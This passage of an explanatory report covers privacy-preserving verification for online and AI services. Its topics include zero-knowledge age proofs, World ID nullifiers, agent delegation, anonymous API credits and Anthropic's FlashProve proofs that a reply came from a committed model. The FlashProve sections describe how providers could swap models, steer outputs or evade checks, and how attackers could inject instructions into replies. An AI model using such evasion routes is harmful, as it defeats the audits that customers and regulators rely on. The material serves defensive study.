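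An error in the proof system could let false statements through. Trail of Bits, the Internet Security Research Group and an academic panel each reviewed Longfellow in 2025, and its developers fixed the problems the reviewers found. A peer-reviewed journal published the scheme in 2026. Websites also have to check that each proof uses a circuit from an approved list, so that a malicious app cannot substitute a weaker one.

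### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, opposes all mandatory age checks. On 18 August 2026 it published *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets* (Barnett, 2026), its case against relying on these proofs.

Its most serious technical claim is that each use of an age token creates a link back to the issuer, which "could track every time that credential is used". This is wrong for the zero-knowledge mode of Longfellow and the EU app. The website checks the proof against a published list of issuers' keys without contacting the issuer, and the proof contains nothing the issuer could recognise later. The claim is partly true of the plain fallback, where an issuer and a website could cooperate to match their records.

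The EFF also cites Yivi's finding that ordinary users did not have the proofs, which was a fair criticism of the app at the time. It adds that a researcher used a browser extension to get the same "over 18" token accepted repeatedly. The Commission's design prevents this by requiring a fresh random number in every check, so the bypass suggests a flaw in the software rather than the cryptography. Websites that run the faulty software are still vulnerable to the bypass.

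Corby, who heads the Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body for companies that sell age checks, replied directly to the EFF. Corby argues that the EFF blames the technology for bad deployments, that zero-knowledge proofs do not need a single issuer, and that independent audits against international standards can catch poor designs. The designers address tracking, replay and collusion in detail in the Commission's threat model, which does not mention the EFF.

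None of these replies answers the EFF's warning that a government could press an issuer to cut somebody off from online services. With the three-month expiry, the issuer would only have to refuse a renewal. Having several issuers helps only if the same government cannot press them all. More than 400 security researchers have signed an open letter saying that age checks would do more harm than good even with privacy protections. In *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi of the browser company Brave also warn of exclusion and new points of control. Cryptography cannot settle this dispute, which is about whether people should need a credential to use a website at all.

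The EFF also pointed out in an earlier article that, where privacy law is weak, little restricts what a website may ask for. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only the answer to a question, but a website can ask more questions. The EU's age credential limits what a website can learn because it contains only age statements, while a full ID in a phone wallet has no such limit.

### Use by AI services

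No major AI service appears to accept zero-knowledge proofs of age yet, but European law may change that. *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) reports that the proposed EU KIDS Act would extend age checks to AI services as well as social media, app stores and games, and would use the EU's digital identity wallets for these checks in the long term.

An AI service that adopted the EU app would learn that somebody had unlocked an app holding a valid adult credential at the moment of the check, but not who typed the next message. It also could not tell whether a thousand new accounts belonged to a thousand adults or to one, because unlinkability is designed to hide repeated use.

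## World ID: proving that an account belongs to one human

An AI service that gives each person one free trial has to recognise someone who signs up twice. World ID lets a service do this without learning who the person is. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises once, and an app on their phone then makes zero-knowledge proofs for the services they use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World (called Worldcoin until 2024), the project behind World ID. UC Today's *What If You Weren’t Actually There?* reports the company's figure of more than 18 million verified people in 160 countries.

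On 19 October 2026 World made its identity check for Zoom calls generally available and announced a package for banks, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026). Knudsen (2026), in *Denne løsningen skal «bevise» at du er et menneske*, described this as a roll-out to Zoom and several banks. That description seems premature for banks, because the announcement doesn't show that any bank has adopted the package.

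### Enrolment and the list of accounts

The Orb photographs both eyes and turns the pattern of each iris into a string of bits called an iris code. Two scans of the same eye never give exactly the same code, so World checks whether the new code is close to any earlier one. This comparison has to be extremely accurate. With 18 million people enrolled, a system that wrongly matched one pair of strangers in ten million would turn away about five in six newcomers.

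If nothing matches, the newcomer's World ID account receives a signed credential. World released the current version of the protocol, 4.0, in April 2026. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* explains that earlier versions tied the credential to one device, while an account can now have several devices and replace its keys. The accounts are the leaves of a Merkle tree, and World publishes the tree's root on its own blockchain.

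When a service asks for a proof, the phone shows that:

1. its account is in the tree,
2. it holds the secret key of a device registered to that account,
3. the account has an unexpired credential from the issuer the service named,
4. a code called a nullifier comes from this account, this service and this action, such as "free trial".

The service sees the root, the issuer and the nullifier, but not the account. World's published code, *world-id-authenticator 0.9.0* on Docs.rs, uses Groth16, a zkSNARK that needs a trusted setup.

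Version 4.0 also offers a Selfie Check, which needs no Orb and is meant for less sensitive uses. A service that wants one account per human should therefore ask for the Orb credential.

### One person at two services

Earlier versions made the nullifier by hashing the user's secret with the service and action. TACEO, the Austrian company that built the replacement, points out that anyone who stole the secret could recompute all the owner's past nullifiers and reconstruct their history. The new nullifier also depends on a second secret, which is split across a network of servers so that no single server has all of it.

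The phone and the network compute the code together using an oblivious pseudorandom function, which keeps each side's input hidden from the other. A toy version uses remainders after division by 23, like the earlier Schnorr example. In this version, the network's secret is 4, and Ana signs up for a free trial at service A.

1. Ana's phone hashes her account, the service and the action to a number, here 3.
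2. The phone picks a random number, here 2, and sends 3² = 9. This hides the 3.
3. The network raises 9 to the power of its secret. 9⁴ leaves 6, and the network returns 6.
4. The phone undoes its own step by raising 6 to the power 6, which leaves 12. (The exponents 2 and 6 cancel because 2·6 = 12, which is 1 when counting in elevens.)

The result, 12, is also what 3⁴ leaves. The phone has obtained it without learning the 4 or revealing the 3, and it hashes the result to get the nullifier. If Ana tries again at service A, and then signs up at service B, the numbers are:

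| Sign-up | Hashed input | Random number | Sent | Returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A, first time | 3 | 2 | 9 | 6 | **12** |
| Service A, second time | 3 | 5 | 13 | 18 | **12** |
| Service B | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 | **2** |

Service A receives the same code twice and can refuse the second account. Service B receives an unrelated code, so the two companies cannot find Ana by comparing their lists. The network receives only 9, 13 and 6, which do not reveal that the same person sent them.

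The service has to keep a list of used codes, because both of Ana's proofs at service A are valid. It also has to keep the name of the action fixed, because the same person gets a different code for a different action, as Nethermind's developer guide *Nullifier Tracking* explains. If the service renamed "free trial" to "spring trial", Ana could sign up again.

A server that used the wrong secret would also give Ana a fresh code, so the network uses a variant of Schnorr's protocol to prove that it used the secret matching its published key. TACEO calculates that a user in Austria would wait 315 milliseconds for an answer if 7 of 13 servers around the world had to respond, and 515 milliseconds if 9 did. The phone also needs about a second to make the proof that authorises the request.

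Requiring more servers makes collusion harder but breakdowns more likely. If enough operators combined their pieces of the key, they could compute the code of every account at a given service and look for matches, since there are only millions of accounts to try. IPTF, an Ethereum Foundation group that works on privacy for institutions, notes another drawback of such networks, which is that changing the key changes the codes. Everyone could then register again, so TACEO's servers can replace their pieces without changing the key.

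Least Authority's *OPRF Circom Circuits Security Audit Report* (2026) found six faults in the code for these proofs, none rated above medium severity, and TACEO fixed them all. The auditors did not examine the verifier and recommended a separate review of it. The verifier must make several checks that the designers left out of the proof to keep it small.

A code that works only once cannot serve as a login, so for return visits the phone uses a session proof, which shows that the same World ID is being used again. World's documentation, *world-id-primitives 0.9.0* on Docs.rs, warns that session proofs do not guarantee uniqueness, and one person can open many sessions. An AI service would need a nullifier when the customer signs up and session proofs after that.

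### Personhood credentials

World ID is one version of a more general idea, the personhood credential. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires that an issuer give each eligible person at most one credential, and that the holder appear at each service under a separate, unlinkable pseudonym. The issuer could be a government or a private body, and it need not use biometrics. A national digital ID with a nullifier added could qualify.

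Adler and colleagues argue that AI makes it cheap to run large numbers of convincing fake people, that CAPTCHA puzzles no longer stop them, and that demanding full identification would sacrifice too much privacy. A limited supply of credentials would make fake crowds more expensive. They do not claim that credential holders are honest or write their own messages. They also don't promise one account per human across the internet, because the limit applies to each issuer separately. A service that accepted credentials from ten issuers could admit the same person ten times.

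### Sold and borrowed accounts

Like a passkey login, a World ID proof does not show who is holding the phone. In May 2023 sellers in China were advertising verified World IDs for about $30. Worldcoin acknowledged that some people had taken payment to have their eyes scanned for an ID that went to a buyer's phone. In September 2024 Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told parliament that police were investigating seven people over the buying and selling of Worldcoin accounts and tokens.

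Selling accounts puts a price on them but does not create extra humans, because a sold account still counts only once at each service. At the 2023 price, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's complaint would have cost $720,000, or about 4.5 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. That would put off most spammers, but probably not a laboratory that wanted to copy a leading model.

Version 4.0 may have made it easier to lend an account, because an account can have several devices and nothing in the proof distinguishes the owner's second phone from a friend's phone or a program's key. But an owner who can recover an account can also take it back from a buyer, which makes buying one riskier.

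World's answer is to also check faces. On Zoom, according to Particle.news' *World Rolls Out Major World ID Upgrade*, it compares the picture the Orb took at enrolment, a live scan from the user's device and the current video frame before showing a "Verified Human" badge. This is much better evidence that the account's owner is present, but its accuracy depends on the cameras and face-matching software, not on the zero-knowledge proof.

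Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication* quotes Matt Moynahan, who heads the deepfake-detection company GetReal Security, calling World ID a "point-in-time verification system". His company sells a competing approach, but the criticism is fair. Someone else can take over after the check, so a service that wants to prevent this has to repeat the check. Even constant checks would not help much in a text chat, where the owner could sit in front of the camera while a program wrote the messages.

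### Regulators and the iris scans

The proofs hide a person's irises from the services they use, but that person still has to show them to World. Several authorities have objected to how World collects the scans:

- Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning in May 2024. The commissioner found that collecting face and iris images was unnecessary and excessive, and that keeping them for up to ten years to train AI was too long.
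- Bavaria's data protection authority, which supervises World for the EU, ordered it in December 2024 to introduce a deletion procedure that complied with EU law.
- Brazil's authority barred World in January 2025 from paying people for scans, because payment could interfere with free consent.
- Kenya's High Court ordered World in May 2025 to delete biometric data it had collected there. The court found that World had not carried out a proper impact assessment and had used cryptocurrency to induce consent.

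World replies that it no longer stores complete iris codes. It splits each code into pieces and gives them to separate organisations, which can compare a newcomer's code with the earlier ones without reassembling any code. World says the Orb sends its images to the user's phone and then deletes its own copies. It argues that the split codes are anonymous data and appealed against the Bavarian order.

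Splitting the codes reduces the harm from a theft at one organisation, but it does not address the objection about paying for consent. Deletion is a harder problem, because the system needs some record of every eye to recognise it again. If World erased everything derived from a person's irises, that person could enrol a second time and receive a new set of nullifiers.

### Letting an agent act for a person

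Many people now want software agents to shop, book and search for them, so a service that blocked every program would also turn away real customers. World's AgentKit lets a person connect an agent to their World ID. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* calls the result a "human-backed agent". The documentation of Browserbase, which runs web browsers for AI agents, describes the process:

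1. A person whom the Orb has verified registers the address of a cryptocurrency wallet in AgentBook, a public registry on World's blockchain.
2. The agent signs a message with the wallet's secret key when it contacts a service.
3. The service checks the signature and whether the registry links that address to a verified human.

This is less private than a nullifier. An agent that uses one address everywhere gives every service the same identifier, so the services can compare records. Browserbase notes that the agent can use the same wallet for payments, which would also connect its visits to a public payment history. Using a separate wallet for each service would reduce the problem.

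The registration shows that a verified human once approved the address, but not that this person knows what the agent is doing now. Anyone who steals the wallet's key can also act under that approval.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South, Marro and colleagues, describes a fuller kind of permission. The scheme builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", and uses three signed records. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and the third, a delegation token, links the two and specifies what the agent may do and for how long. A user could let an agent read a calendar until Friday but not send email, and a service could reject any request outside those limits.

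South and colleagues mainly aim for accountability. Their basic design uses ordinary signatures, which let a service trace an action to a user, while AgentKit keeps the user's name hidden. AgentKit's evidence is enough for a service that allows ten free searches per person. The delegation token is better suited to a bank that receives a payment order from an agent, because the bank needs to know whose money it is and whether the customer authorised the payment.

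### Anonymous prepaid access

Some AI services mainly need to know that a customer has paid. *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, proposes a way for customers to deposit money once and then send requests to a language model anonymously. The provider could not tell from the payments which customer sent a request, or whether two requests came from the same customer. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain that would hold the deposits.

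The user chooses a secret key k, deposits an amount D and adds a hash of k to a public list. Each request uses a numbered ticket, starting from 0, and has a maximum price C. If a request costs less than C, the server signs a refund. With each request the user proves that their key is on the list and that, for ticket number i and total refunds R,

(i + 1) · C ≤ D + R.

A $100 deposit with a maximum price of 20 cents per request gives 500 tickets. If the requests cost only 5 cents each, the refunds total $75, enough for another 375 tickets.

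The system also has to stop people from using a ticket twice. For each ticket, the user's software computes a number, a, by hashing k with the ticket number. It then sends x, which is a hash of the request, and y = k + a·x, along with a nullifier that is the same every time someone uses that ticket. One pair of x and y does not reveal k, but two pairs from the same ticket do. For example, if k = 7 and a = 3, again counting in elevens, and the user spends the ticket on two requests with x = 4 and x = 5, then y is 8 for the first and 0 for the second. Subtracting the first y from the second gives a = 0 − 8 = 3, and then k = 8 − 3·4 = 7. Reusing a nonce exposes a Schnorr key in the same way. Anyone who works out k can claim the deposit.

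Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit that the provider can destroy if a user breaks its rules, for example by asking for help building a weapon. The provider cannot keep the money, so it gains nothing directly from false accusations.

In a reply to *ZK API Usage Credits*, a former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face warns that a provider could group requests by length and timing. The engineer also warns that a dishonest provider could underpay refunds, because an anonymous customer cannot complain without giving up their anonymity. The engineer suggests offering a few fixed request sizes at flat prices, which would remove the refunds but raise costs by an estimated 20 to 40%. According to another reply, the deposit is public, so observers can see who is paying for private AI before that person asks anything. The text of the prompts can also identify their author. A team at Zeko, a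 blockchain project, has built a demonstration of most of the design, but without the penalty for reusing tickets.

These credits do not limit anyone to one account, since a rich customer can make a thousand deposits. They would also make copying harder to detect, because providers look for accounts that send unusually many similar questions, and they could not count unlinkable requests by account.

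## FlashProve: proving that a reply came from a committed model

FlashProve lets a caller check which model is answering, whereas passkeys, age proofs and World ID let a service check its callers. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of advanced AI, published this research prototype on 2 November 2026 with researchers from EPFL in Lausanne, MIT and StarkWare, a company that builds proof systems for blockchains.

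Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives another reason for such a check besides the secret substitution of cheaper models: an attacker could tamper with the text on its way out. According to Constantin, the company describes the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". The code is public, and anyone may reuse it.

### What one proof states

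By default, a FlashProve proof shows roughly that the prover holds weights matching a given commitment, and that the integer version of the model, run with those weights on the given tokens, gives its highest score to the given next token. The statement contains the commitment, a window of up to 1,024 tokens and the token that follows. The witness contains the weights, every intermediate value and the random numbers that hide the weights. Drawing on Anthropic's technical report, 孙 (2026) reports in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* that the model's architecture (the number and kind of its layers) stays public.

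*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a competing prover and compares it with FlashProve. Solberg notes that FlashProve also has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser rule than greedy decoding. The default setting proves only the first token, so a provider sending a 300-token answer could take that token from the promised model and write the other 299 with a cheaper one.

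### Committing to the weights

Before proving anything, the provider encodes the weights and commits to the encoded values by putting them in a Merkle tree. FlashProve uses a Reed-Solomon code, which turns a list of numbers into a formula and records the formula's value at many more points than are needed to recover the list. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few points, so changing even one weight changes most of the recorded values.

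Each proof opens this tree at random positions, and each opened value could reveal something about the weights. Sable does not mask these values. Solberg calculates that a customer could reconstruct the entire model from about 19,000 Sable proofs, and therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve has to protect secret weights, so it uses a hiding commitment. The usual way to build one is to mix random numbers into the list before encoding it. Suppose the secret weight is 7, its random companion is 3, and the encoding records the remainder when 7 + 3x is divided by 11, for x = 1, 2 and so on. The first recorded value is 10. Someone who sees only this value learns nothing about the weight, because every possible weight has some companion that would give 10. Anyone who also has the second value, 2, can work out the weight by subtraction, as with a reused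 ticket in Crapis and Buterin's system.

More random numbers make more openings safe, but the supply is finite. This very likely explains the limit Solberg reports of 688,127 batches of requests per FlashProve commitment. The limit is set in batches because the requests in a batch share the same openings of the weights. At 24 requests per batch, it allows about 16.5 million requests. At the speed Anthropic measured, one graphics processor would take almost five years to use up a commitment, but a thousand would take under two days.

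Preparing Llama 4 Maverick, the Meta model in Anthropic's test, takes about 39 minutes and produces a file of about 2.15 gigabytes that the provider keeps. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that a customer downloads 6.5 megabytes once and then only one proof per request.

FlashProve's commitment hides the model's weights, which makes the commitment harder for customers to check. With Sable, anyone who has a copy of an open model can recompute the commitment and see whether it matches. FlashProve's commitment includes random numbers, so customers can't do this unless the provider discloses them. Otherwise, customers have to rely on the model's developer to vouch for the commitment.

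### Replacing the model with whole numbers

Most services run their models in floating-point arithmetic, where the result can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Solberg points out that a model's results also vary with the software and with the number of requests the chip handles at once, and that one changed token alters everything after it. The same model may therefore give several different replies to the same input.

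FlashProve avoids this by defining an integer version of the model. Each weight becomes a small whole number with a scale that it shares with other weights. For example, 0.37 becomes 47 with a scale of 1/128. A fixed rule determines how to round after each step, so every computer gets the same answer. For the test, the researchers started from a public version of Maverick that somebody else had reduced to four bits per weight, which allows only 16 values. They converted this version to integers, and their proofs are about the resulting model, which is a different function from the one that Meta released.

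### Recording the computation

Once a reply is finished, separate hardware runs the text through the integer model and records the matrix products, the roundings and the outputs of the nonlinear functions. This record makes up most of the witness.

Maverick has about 400 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion for each token. It is a mixture of experts, so some of its layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts. In each of these layers, a small component called the router scores 128 experts and sends the token to the highest-scoring one. One further expert processes every token. FlashProve records only the experts that ran, so the proving work depends on the weights used for each token, not on the model's total. The proof must also show that the router's choice was correct, because otherwise a provider could send each token to whichever expert produced the output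 the provider wanted. The customer does not learn which expert the router chose.

The weights take up about 232 gigabytes, and the Nvidia H100 in the test holds 80. FlashProve keeps the weights in the computer's main memory and loads them onto the GPU in sections, so one H100 is enough if the machine has about 290 gigabytes of main memory.

### Why checking a product is cheaper than computing it

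Matrix multiplication accounts for most of a language model's arithmetic. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product without repeating it. Take these three tables, in which a semicolon separates the rows:

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 50).

The prover claims that A times B is C. The check goes as follows:

1. After the prover has fixed C, the verifier picks a random list of numbers, here r = (1, 3).
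2. The verifier multiplies B by r. The first row gives 5·1 + 6·3 = 23 and the second gives 7·1 + 8·3 = 31.
3. It multiplies A by (23, 31) and gets (85, 193).
4. It multiplies C by r. The rows give 19·1 + 22·3 = 85 and 43·1 + 50·3 = 193, so the two results agree.

If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 196 and the verifier would have rejected the claim. But errors can cancel out. With 46 and 49 in the bottom row, the result is again 193. A different list, such as (1, 4), exposes these errors, because the correct row gives 243 and the false one 242. A prover that knew r in advance could choose errors that cancel, so it must commit to C before it learns r. If each number in r is picked at random from a range of p values and the arithmetic keeps remainders after division by a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p.

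Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while the check takes 3n². For n = 5,000, the product takes 125 billion multiplications and the check takes 75 million, about 1,700 times fewer.

A customer cannot run this check on a secret model, since it requires A, B and C. The prover has to carry out a version of it on committed numbers. Sable does so by also combining the rows at random. With row multipliers of 1 and 2, the two rows of A combine to (7, 10), and the result (85, 193) combines to 85 + 2·193 = 471. The whole matrix product then comes down to one claim:

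7·23 + 10·31 = 471.

This is a sum of products, so the verifier can check it using sumcheck (the method that Longfellow uses for age proofs) without adding it up. At the end, the verifier needs only one value derived from each table, and it checks these values against the commitments.

FlashProve applies the same principle through an interactive oracle proof, in which the prover commits to encoded tables of its working and opens a few random positions. It combines this with the Fiat-Shamir transform. Further tests show that the committed tables are close to valid encodings, so a prover can't pass by committing to arbitrary numbers. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports Anthropic's view that the proofs would also withstand quantum computers because they rely on hash functions, whereas Schnorr's protocol relies on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer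 could solve.

FlashProve computes with remainders after division by a prime just below 2⁶⁴. If the prime were too small, a wrong result could differ from the right one by a multiple of the prime and pass the check. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers stays below 2²⁹, well within FlashProve's range. Sable uses a 31-bit prime for speed, and Solberg has to prove for every operation that the numbers cannot become too large for it.

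### Checking the other steps against tables

The matrix check covers only sums of products, so rounding needs a separate proof. Suppose the integer model divides 471 by 16 and rounds down to 29. The prover supplies the remainder, 7, and shows that 471 = 16·29 + 7 and that 7 appears in a table of the integers from 0 to 15. Without the table, a dishonest prover could claim that the answer was 28 and the remainder 23.

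Tables can also replace functions that are awkward to express with additions and multiplications. Language models use the exponential function, for example, to decide how much weight each earlier token should get. An integer model can look its values up in a list of precomputed, rounded results. A tiny list for 5·e⁻ˣ would contain three pairs:

| Input | Output | Pair written as one number (10 · input + output) |
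|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 21 |

FlashProve and Sable both handle nonlinear functions with tables. To check its lookups, Sable uses a method called LogUp. Suppose a calculation looks up the inputs 1, 0 and 1, which gives the numbers 12, 5 and 12. The prover commits to these and to a count of how often it used each row: 5 once, 12 twice and 21 never. The verifier then picks a random number, say 37, and the prover has to show that

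1/(37 − 12) + 1/(37 − 5) + 1/(37 − 12) = 1/(37 − 5) + 2/(37 − 12) + 0/(37 − 21).

Both sides equal 0.11125. If the prover had used a false output of 3 for one of the 1s, that lookup would have become 13 and the left side about 0.1129. The prover has to fix its counts before it learns the random number, so it can't adjust them to make up the difference. (The real method uses remainders instead of decimals and joins each input to its output with random multipliers.)

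A single equation can cover all the lookups a language model needs. Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups for one run of a 32-billion-weight model on 16,384 tokens.

### The test on Llama 4 Maverick

The researchers measured FlashProve on one H100 with 24 processor cores, using windows of 1,024 tokens. They proved requests one at a time and in batches. The figures for one and 24 requests come from 孙, and Razzaq gives the speed for 64:

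| Requests in a batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch | GPU time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 17.6 | 58 seconds | 58 seconds |
| 24 | about 110 | 223 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| 64 | about 123 | about 530 seconds | 8.3 seconds |

Batches of 24 increase the GPU's throughput about sixfold. Batches of 64 add little more and, according to FlashProve's performance guide, are unreliable on an 80-gigabyte card.

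FlashProve's headline speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the window, including the prompt. In the main test, each proof checked a single output token, so the GPU confirmed 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds. When the researchers had FlashProve check every token of the replies, the proving time did not measurably change, because a model processing a finished text calculates scores for the next token at every position. The record therefore already contains most of the computation needed for the extra checks. In this second test, FlashProve checked about 39 reply tokens per second.

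For comparison, the researchers ran Maverick on eight H100s with vLLM, a common program for serving language models. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as processing the same requests, and about 94 times as long at the highest load they tested. At the lower ratio, the 223 seconds spent on a batch correspond to about three seconds of serving. The vLLM time covers only prefill, when a model reads its input all at once. Writing a reply token by token takes more GPU time per token, so the proving overhead for an ordinary conversation would probably be lower.

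Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Checking on one thread takes only 21 seconds, so an auditor with many proofs can save time by checking a different one on each thread. The customer needs neither the weights nor a GPU to check a proof. The only earlier proof of the same model, by the open-source system VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, although on a much smaller machine.

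### How long a customer waits

A batch of 24 windows contains 24 · 1,024 = 24,576 tokens. At 110 tokens per second, the GPU needs about 223 seconds. The check takes another 17 seconds, so a customer whose request goes straight into a batch can verify the reply after about four minutes, plus the time to download the proof. A request that just misses a batch may have to wait for that batch to finish, which brings the total to almost eight minutes. If traffic is light, the provider can prove a request alone in about a minute, but it gives up the savings from batching.

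The proof takes four minutes, which is too long to wait for a chatbot's answer, so the provider sends the reply immediately and the proof later. 孙 notes that if an attacker has inserted malicious instructions into a reply, the customer may act on them before noticing that the proof is missing, and that secrets leaked through a reply stay leaked. FlashProve is therefore better suited to audits than to stopping an attack as it happens.

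Anthropic suggests, among other uses, that a company could prove before releasing new software that a particular model had spent at least a million tokens examining a code change without finding a security hole. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 could prove this in about two and a half hours. But the prototype would have to split the million tokens into almost a thousand windows, each holding only about 750 words of English. A model that saw so little of a program at a time would miss many faults that depend on how distant parts of the code interact.

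Anthropic also proposes that regulators use the proofs, as part of an agreement to slow AI development, to check that a company's chips are answering requests and not training a more powerful model. The proofs can show that certain replies were computed but not what the company's other chips were doing, and 孙 reports that the method does not rule out training at the same time.

### When the integer model picks another token

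The researchers compared FlashProve's integer model with the 16-bit version of Maverick on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. According to Solberg, the two models' top-ranked tokens differed at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

This is a serious problem for an honest provider that serves the original model and uses the integer version only for proofs. At the lower rate, the default check would fail for about one token in 15. If the disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would have about a 0.1% chance of matching at every token. The true chance is probably higher, because a model tends to assign a higher probability to its top choice of next token in its own writing than in someone else's article. Still, a strict check of every token would reject many honest replies, which may be why the optional setting uses a looser rule. A looser rule also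 accepts more than one token at some positions, which lets a dishonest provider steer the reply to some extent.

Song considers the integer model a fundamental flaw in this approach because it is not the model the provider runs. Song adds that a missing proof can leak information. Whether the two models agree depends on their hidden activations, so someone who sends enough requests will learn something about the model from which replies the provider cannot prove. Song has designed a competing system that checks the floating-point calculation directly, but the objection does not depend on whether that system succeeds.

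A provider could remove the mismatch by serving the integer model. Customers would then get exactly the model in the proofs, though it might be slightly worse than the original. Solberg's measurements suggest that the loss can be small even when many tokens change. Sable's integer version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B picks a different token from the original at 13.7% of positions. Solberg also ran MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, on two later Qwen3 models, and the integer versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals. Anthropic's researchers did not run such a test, so nobody knows how well the integer version of Maverick answers questions.

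FlashProve also leaves out parts of an ordinary chat service. It does not check random sampling, and the customer needs the model's full input, so the provider cannot keep a system prompt secret. A provider can also cut a reply short without detection, because the proof is still valid for the shorter reply. Sable prevents this by including the stopping rule in the statement it proves.

### What the Lean proofs cover

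Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that Claude's design choices can be hard to audit, so the researchers used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove the protocol's main security guarantees: completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

A theorem about a protocol does not automatically apply to the program that people run. FlashProve includes three programs, and Lean covers them to different degrees:

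| Program | What it does | Evidence that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lean verifier | checks proofs slowly, as a reference | a Lean proof that it accepts only what the soundness theorem covers |
| C++ verifier | checks proofs in everyday use | tests, in which it agreed with the Lean verifier on every proof |
| Prover | makes proofs on the provider's GPU | tests and human review |

A bug in the C++ verifier could make it accept a false proof. The tests make this less likely but cannot cover every proof an attacker might devise. A customer with a lot at stake can also run the slower Lean verifier.

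Faults in the prover mostly endanger the provider. A correct verifier rejects false statements no matter what software produced them, but the prover has to keep the weights secret. If it reused a random number meant to mask a weight, its proofs could still pass every check while gradually leaking the weights. The Lean theorem on zero knowledge does not rule out this fault, because it covers the protocol and not the GPU code.

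Someone also has to confirm that the theorems mean what the researchers intended. Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the theorem as written. If the theorem's definition of "accept" or "model output" were subtly wrong, the proof would be valid but would not protect the customer. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code all describe the same system. Anthropic has published an interactive tool to help people compare them.

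Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an article on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, similarly advises that Lean code provides an important signal, but that readers should run certain tests before they rely on code written by an AI. This applies to FlashProve to the extent that Claude wrote the definitions and theorems. Even so, reading definitions is much easier than auditing an entire proof system by hand, so the Lean work considerably reduces what an outsider has to take on trust.

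### The Fiat-Shamir result of 2025

Security proofs for systems like FlashProve usually treat the hash function as an ideal random function. Solberg explains that in this model, the chance that an attacker gets a false statement accepted is at most a small error probability multiplied by the number of hash queries the attacker makes, not counting the chance of a hash collision. At the 128-bit security level that FlashProve aims for, an attacker who made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have about a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of success.

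Real hash functions, however, are fixed programs that anyone can run. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows that this difference can matter. For a well-known type of proof based on sumcheck, the paper presents calculations for which a dishonest prover could get a false result accepted. Changing the hash function would not solve the problem, because an attacker could design a new calculation to suit the new function. Cryptographers had known since around 2000 that such failures were possible in theory, but the earlier examples were artificial protocols that nobody would use.

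The attack requires a specially designed calculation that evaluates the same hash function that generates the challenges. A FlashProve provider cannot freely choose the calculation, since the architecture is public and the same for every request. Meta also trained Maverick's weights to predict text, not to compute hashes. The 2025 result therefore poses little danger to proofs about Maverick, as long as the commitment contains Meta's weights.

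A provider with a secret model has more freedom because it chooses the weights. A large enough network could in principle compute a hash function with weights chosen for that purpose. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov did not show that weights alone would be enough for their attack, and fitting the hash into a fixed number of layers would be difficult. But a proof that assumes an ideal hash function, whether on paper or in Lean, cannot rule out such an attack. Customers are better protected if they accept a commitment only from a developer they trust, because the attacker would have to persuade that developer to vouch for specially designed weights.

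## What it costs to prove the replies of large models

Proving a request with FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as processing it. Several other groups have built provers for language models since 2024, and costs have fallen quickly. Proving every reply would still be far too expensive for a busy service, but proving a random sample would require only about 5% more hardware.

### From GPT-2 to models with 30 billion weights

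Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM, published in 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA-2 over 2,048 tokens. A year later, Qu and colleagues' zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. Qu and colleagues did not state how many tokens the run covered, but Xia and colleagues infer 32 from the sizes of the tables, which would put the proving time at about 0.7 seconds per token.

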